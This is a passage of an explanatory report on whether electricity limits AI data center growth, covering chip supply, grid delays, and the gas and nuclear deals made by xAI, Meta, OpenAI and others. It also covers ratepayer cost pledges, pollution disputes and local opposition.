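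Something like this had already happened at Microsoft. In late 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was asked on the podcast Bg2 whether there would soon be too much computing capacity, according to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*. In the fuller quotation given by Tom's Hardware, he said that a company which can't build fast enough close to power "may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory", and that this was his problem today. He said he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings ready for chips, with power and cooling in place. That supports Musk's prediction for one company, but Nadella was describing a shortage of finished, connected sites more than of electricity.

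Huang's comments suggest the opposite, although the press has often misreported them. According to the transcript of Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on August 26, Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by 70% next year. Huang said that demand was growing by much more, but that "our supply allows us to confidently deliver 70%". Chen (2026), in *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%*, instead wrote that Nvidia could meet only about 70% of its customers' demand, and Bao and Zhang, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*, attributed the same claim to Huang. Fortune (2026) reported that demand was growing by 100%. If demand doubles while supply grows by 70%, supply meets about 85% of it, or somewhat less if customers are already waiting for chips this year.

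Nvidia was short of chips in a year when Musk had expected a surplus, and the shortage that Zuckerberg thought was easing in 2024 had come back. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, estimates unmet demand at more than $100 billion next year and reports that Nvidia named memory as its biggest constraint. Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of its 2028 fiscal year, according to CFO Dive.

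But strong sales don't prove that buyers can switch the chips on. Huang told the same investors that customers now have to secure land, power and a building two or three years ahead. Bao and Zhang report that Broadcom, which is making OpenAI's first chip, also said these needs will decide when new capacity arrives. A company that expects to wait for both chips and power has good reason to order chips early, and some of those chips could end up in storage.

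Nvidia's revenue indicates roughly how much power its chips need. Huang said the company earns about $25 billion per gigawatt from its current systems and will earn about $40 billion from the next ones, so its $89 billion of data center revenue last quarter represents roughly 2–4 GW. Next year's forecast implies about 16 GW worldwide. Patel estimated in February that the world had 20–25 GW of AI computing, and a current estimate is roughly 33 GW. The two estimates use different methods, but they suggest that companies have switched on around 10 GW in ten months, about as much as Nvidia probably sold. They are too rough to rule out a few gigawatts of idle chips.

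Some reports describe a chip surplus. Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose*, cites a Wall Street Journal story that Nvidia had faced an "avalanche" of wafers and memory because its products had become too expensive even for major cloud providers. He also cites the AI critic Ed Zitron, who claims that about half of the chips Nvidia has sold are sitting in warehouses. The Journal's story is hard to reconcile with what Nvidia told investors. It also attributes the surplus to prices, and chips that go unsold because they cost too much would not confirm Musk's prediction about power.

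On this evidence, Musk was probably early. Some companies have chips they can't plug in, but the industry as a whole still wants more chips than it can get.

### Too little electricity, or too few connections

Goldman Sachs agrees with Musk about the longer term. In *The AI race is hitting an energy wall*, Mills (2026) quotes Jason Tofsky, a senior banker there, calling power "probably the forever bottleneck". The bank reports that about 2,600 GW of proposed American power plants and storage are waiting for a grid connection, and that a project typically takes about five years from applying to operating. It also counts 86 projects canceled or seriously delayed since January.

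Gillett, who thinks the country has enough electricity, blames similar delays on how grid operators handle connections. They generally study projects in the order developers apply, so a valuable project can wait behind a doubtful one. On this view, the bottleneck is a set of procedures that the government could change fairly quickly.

Goldman's figures mostly describe construction and connection delays, so they fit Gillett's explanation at least as well as Tofsky's "forever". However, Goldman links 76 of the 86 troubled projects directly to local opposition, which faster studies by grid operators would not reduce. A larger shortage may also be coming. Liu reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centers will need 97 GW by 2028 and be 70 GW short. Gas plants, fuel cells and nuclear projects at the sites would cut that gap to 33 GW. If the forecast is right, the lack of power would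 slow the industry badly but not stop it.

Data centers could close some of the gap by using less power at the busiest hours. Utilities build enough plants and lines to meet the highest demand of the year, which in the United States is about 750 GW, while average use is about 480 GW. On average, about 270 GW of that capacity goes unused. Musk put the spare power at night at 500 GW, but he was comparing average use with more than 1,000 GW of power plants. Some of those plants are solar farms, which produce nothing at night, and others have to stay in reserve.

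A data center that promised to cut back during the peaks could connect without raising them, so the utility would have less to build first. Switching off completely for 50 hours a year would lose the owner about six weeks of operation over 20 years, far less than the time gained by connecting even one year earlier. The owner could also keep running on batteries or generators during those hours. Gillett complains that current rules don't reward this kind of flexibility.

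The 270 GW is more than most forecasts of what American data centers will need by 2030, so if data centers were flexible, the industry could in principle grow through the decade on a grid not much larger than today's. In practice, data centers would get much less than 270 GW. The spare power is often far from where companies want to build, and a local line may be too small to carry a gigawatt at any hour. Existing plants would also have to burn more fuel. And inference is hard to cut back on a hot afternoon unless the company can move requests to another region.

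### What the companies tell investors

People can exaggerate on podcasts with few consequences, but a company selling shares to the public is legally liable for misleading statements in its prospectus. Musk acknowledged the difference in February. When asked why SpaceX might sell shares, he said, "You can't hype companies that might go public."

Anthropic's prospectus lists access to electricity as a major business risk, according to Liu. This agrees with what the company has told the government since 2025, but Anthropic had no permit or subsidy to gain by saying it in a prospectus. Companies can be liable for leaving out a serious risk, though, so prospectuses tend to list everything that might go wrong. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic thinks a lack of power could hurt its business, but weak evidence that it expects this to happen.

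## The gas and nuclear deals, and who pays

AI companies were buying power before their leaders made their best-known statements about it. Amazon bought a data center campus beside a Pennsylvania nuclear plant in March 2024, a month before Zuckerberg told Patel about energy constraints. Microsoft signed a deal for the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island a year before Altman called for a gigawatt a week. Musk was already running gas turbines in Tennessee and Mississippi when he spoke at Davos. The statements can't have caused these deals, and Musk at least was describing a problem he had already faced. The largest gas agreements, for Meta in Louisiana and OpenAI in Ohio, came later, in 2026.

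### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Mississippi

The Memphis grid couldn't support xAI's first Colossus data center, so the company brought in gas turbines. In *Elon Musk's Gas-Powered xAI Data Centers Are Running Into A Big Problem*, Loynds (2026) reports that xAI ran 35 turbines during 2025, then removed some and installed three larger ones. Shelby County, which includes Memphis, granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility*.

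For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators agreed in mid-2025 to let it run them for up to 12 months without an air permit, according to the Daily Memphian's *Plans for Southaven xAI site could mean more air emissions for Memphis* (2025). In March 2026 they approved 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of 1.2 GW, which Oladimeji (2026) reports will also supply a third data center. The temporary fleet kept growing, and regulators counted 69 temporary turbines in July, when the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 MW, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Loynds gives 59 turbines, citing Reuters. Both say their count is at least double what xAI had acknowledged.

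The capacity is close to what Musk's method predicts. Colossus 2 has 946 MW of IT power, and with his margins for cooling and maintenance it would need about 1.6 GW of generation. By that estimate, the 1.2 GW of permanent turbines would not be enough for Colossus 2 alone, so xAI will probably need grid power or another permit.

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April 2026, alleging that the company installed 27 gas turbines between August and December 2025 without the permits that the Clean Air Act requires (NAACP, 2026). *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the turbines have a capacity of at least 495 MW and that the NAACP estimates they could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog.

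xAI's defense is that it relied on the state, which had classed the turbines as mobile because they sat on trailers. On October 30 a federal judge, Debra Brown, ruled that the state's view didn't bind the court and that the plant is not a mobile source. Her ruling lets the case go ahead but doesn't decide it. The federal government has taken both sides of the permit question. The Environmental Protection Agency has long held that such turbines need permits, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. But the Justice Department asked the court in June to dismiss the suit, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security. The court refused on October 19, and Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reports that the department has filed a claim against the NAACP to establish that it can end the case.

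The possible fines may not deter a company in a hurry. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $3.4 million a day if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation. By Musk's method, 495 MW of turbines would support about 290 MW of IT load. The energy-data firm Cleanview, cited by Gaffney, estimates that AI data centers earn $10–12 million a year per megawatt, so 290 MW would bring in $8–10 million a day. An order to shut down the turbines would hurt xAI much more than the fines.

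xAI has also added the eight generators converted from aircraft engines. These have state permits, but Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* reports that the permits allow a 25% higher limit for volatile organic compounds, a group of air pollutants. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which also represents the NAACP, has challenged the approval.

### Gas for Meta and OpenAI

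Meta announced its Louisiana campus, Hyperion, in December 2024. State regulators approved three 754 MW gas plants for it in August 2025, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). In March 2026, Meta and the utility Entergy agreed on seven more. In *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*, Blum (2026) puts the ten plants' total capacity at 7.5 GW and their cost at nearly $11 billion, and calculates that they would raise the state's generation capacity by more than 30%.

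Only part of this is under construction. Louisiana Economic Development, a state agency, announced that Entergy had broken ground on two plants totaling about 1,500 MW and planned to finish them in late 2028. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that one of them is already over its original budget. The regulators plan to vote on the other seven plants on December 16. *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that opponents want a judge to stop the vote because the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public.

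OpenAI's largest project is in Ohio, on the site of a former uranium processing plant. In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a campus that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own and operate. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure will support the campus, including a $33 billion power plant. In February, the US government had announced a 9.2 GW gas plant at the same price, or about $3.6 billion per gigawatt. That is more than twice the estimate for Meta's Louisiana plants, which suggests that the Ohio price includes more or the Louisiana estimate is too low. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW of computing capacity in 2028 and construction to last through 2032.

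*OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans a 3.2 GW campus in Georgia for $30 billion. That is about $9 billion per gigawatt, which is too little to include the chips. The 3.2 GW is the data center's size, not a power plant's, so it can't count as new supply.

### The blocked pipeline in New Mexico

Project Jupiter, a campus in southern New Mexico that Oracle is to lease and run for OpenAI, shows that a site can avoid the grid and still have to wait for permits. Cleanview lists no public plans to connect it to the grid. The original design used gas turbines with diesel backup. According to ConstructConnect, the State Land Office denied five applications related to the project, and the developers withdrew their air permit applications for the turbines on April 27, 2026.

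They switched to as much as 2.45 GW of fuel cells. A fuel cell makes electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so it emits very little nitrogen oxide, but it still needs gas and emits carbon dioxide. *New Mexico Rejects Gas Pipeline for Oracle's 2.5GW Project Jupiter Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that in July the State Land Office rejected a permit for the 17-mile pipeline, citing water consumption, carbon emissions and the small benefit to state revenue. The pipeline company then moved its completion date from mid-August 2026 to February 1, 2027, according to The Next Web (2026).

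Oracle's September warning to the developer was a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from its obligations because of events outside its control. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, explains that Oracle was trying to protect its right to pay late, not to leave the deal. Oracle says the project is on schedule. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projected 1,750 MW of IT power there in the last quarter of 2028, but that projection dates from July, before the notice.

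### Nuclear power: restarts, running plants and new reactors

The nuclear deals involve larger numbers and later dates. The table gives the terms that the companies announced.

| Buyer and seller | Capacity | Signed | Power from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restarts** | | | |
| Microsoft, Constellation (Three Mile Island) | 835 MW for 20 years | Sept. 2024 | 2028, later moved up to 2027 |
| Google, NextEra (Duane Arnold, Iowa) | 615 MW, most of it for Google | Oct. 2025 | Early 2029 |
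| **Running plants** | | | |
| Amazon, Talen (Susquehanna, Pennsylvania) | 1,920 MW until 2042 | March 2024, enlarged June 2025 | Already running |
| Meta, Constellation (Clinton, Illinois) | 1,121 MW for 20 years | June 2025 | Already running |
| Meta, Vistra (Ohio and Pennsylvania) | 2,176 MW, plus 433 MW from upgrades | Jan. 2026 | Already running; all upgrades by 2034 |
| **New reactors** | | | |
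| Google, Kairos | 500 MW by 2035 | Oct. 2024 | 2030 |
| Amazon, X-energy | 5 GW by 2039 | Oct. 2024 | Early 2030s |
| Meta, Oklo (Ohio) | 1.2 GW by 2034 | Jan. 2026 | 2030 |
| Meta, TerraPower | Up to 2.8 GW by 2035 | Jan. 2026 | 2032 |

These deals add up to about 16.6 GW, but only the one at Three Mile Island should bring a significant amount of new power by the end of 2028. It involves the reactor that was not damaged in the 1979 accident, which its owner closed in 2019 because it was losing money. The new reactors make up 9.5 GW, more than half the total, and no company has yet run any of these designs commercially.

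Buying the output of a running plant adds no supply by itself. Susquehanna already sends its electricity to the grid. If Amazon takes 1,920 MW of it, the customers who used that power need to get it elsewhere, usually from gas plants running longer. Such a contract can still help if it pays for upgrades, as Meta's deal with Vistra does, or if it keeps a plant from closing. Constellation makes the second argument for Clinton, whose state subsidy ends in 2027. That argument was stronger before electricity demand started rising, because higher prices now give owners a good reason to keep reactors open anyway.

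Altman's personal stakes in new nuclear power predate his statements about AI's needs. He chaired Oklo, which designs small reactors, and took it public in May 2024 through a merger with a company he had founded. He stepped down in April 2025, partly so that Oklo could make deals with AI companies without a conflict of interest. He also invested $375 million in the fusion company Helion in 2021 and chaired its board for years. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with at least 50 MW from 2028, but fusion has never supplied a commercial grid. Altman gains if people believe AI needs new kinds of power plants, though he may have invested because he believed it himself.

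### New supply by the end of 2028

The table below gives the generation capacity, in gigawatts, of plants from these deals that could add power by the end of 2028. The middle column includes only projects that are permitted, under construction or being restored. The right-hand column assumes that every project is finished on time.

| Project | More certain | Everything on time |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Mississippi | 1.20 | 1.78 |
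| xAI, Memphis | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Meta, Louisiana, two plants | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Three Mile Island | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New Mexico fuel cells | 0 | 2.45 |
| OpenAI, Ohio | 0 | 1.12 |
| **Total** | **3.79** | **7.94** |

For Mississippi, the middle column uses the permanent permit and the right-hand column uses the capacity xAI had in July. The Memphis figure is the capacity of the 15 permitted turbines. The Ohio figure is the planned 800 MW of computing multiplied by 1.4 to allow for cooling, on the assumption that new plants supply all of it.

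The deals could therefore provide 4–8 GW, or 8–16% of the 50 GW that Anthropic says the country needs. About 20–30 GW of that 50 GW is probably in place already. Even if all the projects arrive on time, they would cover at most 40% of the remainder, and the more certain ones might cover only an eighth. Sites that run on their own plants also need spare generators, which reduces the load they can support. Most of the growth to 2028 will have to come from the existing grid or from plants outside these deals.

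### What the companies promise to pay

OpenAI promised in January 2026 to pay for the energy infrastructure that its Stargate sites need, either by funding additions to the local grid or by securing its own supply. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted that many details were unclear.

Anthropic was more specific in February, when it promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers and to work on bringing enough new generation online to match their use. Until that generation is online, it will estimate how much its demand raises prices for other customers and cover the increase. A data center can raise other customers' bills even if it pays for all its grid upgrades. When demand grows faster than supply, more expensive plants have to run, which raises the price for everyone who buys on that market.

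Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* lists their commitments. The companies will "build, bring, or buy new generation resources", pay for the grid upgrades their data centers require, and negotiate separate rates that they will pay whether or not they use the electricity. A contract with a reactor that is already running would not meet the first commitment, because the generation must be new. Trump promised the companies approvals within two to four weeks, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable* (2026). But states control many of the permits, as the developers in New Mexico found.

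In an August letter to the governor of Texas, OpenAI (2026) also promised to "pay our own way" and not shift costs onto households or small businesses. *'Families need reliable electricity'* (Cawley, 2026) reports that in November the company promised a national effort to support affordable and reliable electricity.

None of these statements gives a customer an obvious way to make a company pay. The White House fact sheet names no penalty and no body to check compliance. The enforceable terms are in utility contracts, rates that state regulators approve, and state laws, some of which now require data centers to supply their own power.

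The promises are also weaker for leased sites. OpenAI's letter covers "OpenAI-developed projects", but other companies are developing its campuses in Ohio and New Mexico. Anthropic says only that it is exploring ways to address the effects of capacity it leases from existing data centers. Loynds reports that chips at Colossus in Memphis run Anthropic's Claude, so this exception may matter in practice.

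Meta's contract in Louisiana is binding, but it lasts only 15 years, while gas plants commonly run for 30 or more. If Entergy spread the $11 billion evenly over 30 years, about $5.5 billion would be left to recover when the contract ended. Critics fear that other customers would have to pay it if Meta no longer needed the power. Critics also have little information for judging that risk. *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (McEwen, 2026) reports that the regulators voted 3–1 in August 2026 against letting opponents subpoena data on the campus's jobs and power demand.

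### What other customers paid in 2025

Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated the cost to other customers in a *Nature Energy* study. They compared the infrastructure costs tied to data center growth on four American grids in 2025 with what the data centers paid. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports that the data centers paid $3.12 billion of $8.25 billion, or 38%. The result depends on how much of each upgrade the researchers attributed to data centers, which is hard to determine when a new line serves many customers.

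The remaining $5.1 billion is about 1% of what Americans spend on electricity in a year, but it falls on customers of only four grids. The effect on market prices may be larger. The researchers estimate that data centers raised wholesale prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up 30–50% of a household bill, so an increase of that size would add roughly 5–10% if utilities passed it on in full. The study found that lower-income and rural households bear the heaviest burden.

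The study shows that the companies were not generally covering their own costs in 2025, which gives a baseline for judging whether the promises they made in 2026 work. It can't show that they broke those promises, because it covers the year before.

The companies reply that the newer projects are different. Meta says it worked with Entergy so that other customers aren't paying its costs, and Entergy argues that the deals will save those customers billions of dollars. That is possible, because a large customer that pays more than it costs to serve helps cover the grid's fixed costs. Oracle argues in *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico* (Pitcock, 2026) that Project Jupiter can't affect residents' bills because it will make its own power. This is right about the local grid, but the site would compete for gas. Its pipeline could carry about 0.4% of the gas produced in the lower 48 states,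 which is too little to move prices much. Twenty such sites, however, would use about 8%.

### Pollution and the local votes

On-site generation can spare other customers the cost of grid upgrades but still expose neighbors to noise and exhaust. Gaffney describes a constant drone in Southaven that a $7 million sound wall does little to reduce, and reports that one family's children say it keeps them awake.

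The carbon emissions affect everyone. At full flow, the New Mexico pipeline would carry enough gas to release about 8 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. Meta's ten plants would emit about 18 million tons a year if they ran at 70% of capacity and emitted 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour. Together, these emissions would equal nearly 2% of what all American power plants emitted in 2025. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that opposes new gas plants, estimates that emissions linked to data center growth could exceed 460 million tons by 2030, according to Liu. If that is a yearly figure, it looks high. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects data centers to use up to 11.8% of American electricity in 2030, and supplying all of that from gas would emit roughly half as much. Reaching the Sierra Club's figure would take much higher demand or a lot of coal.

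On November 3, 2026, voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Arshad reports. Measures like these tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already organized, so the results overstate how widespread opposition is nationally. In a national survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area. Promises about electricity bills may win over some of these people, but they offer less to those who object to living next to the turbines.
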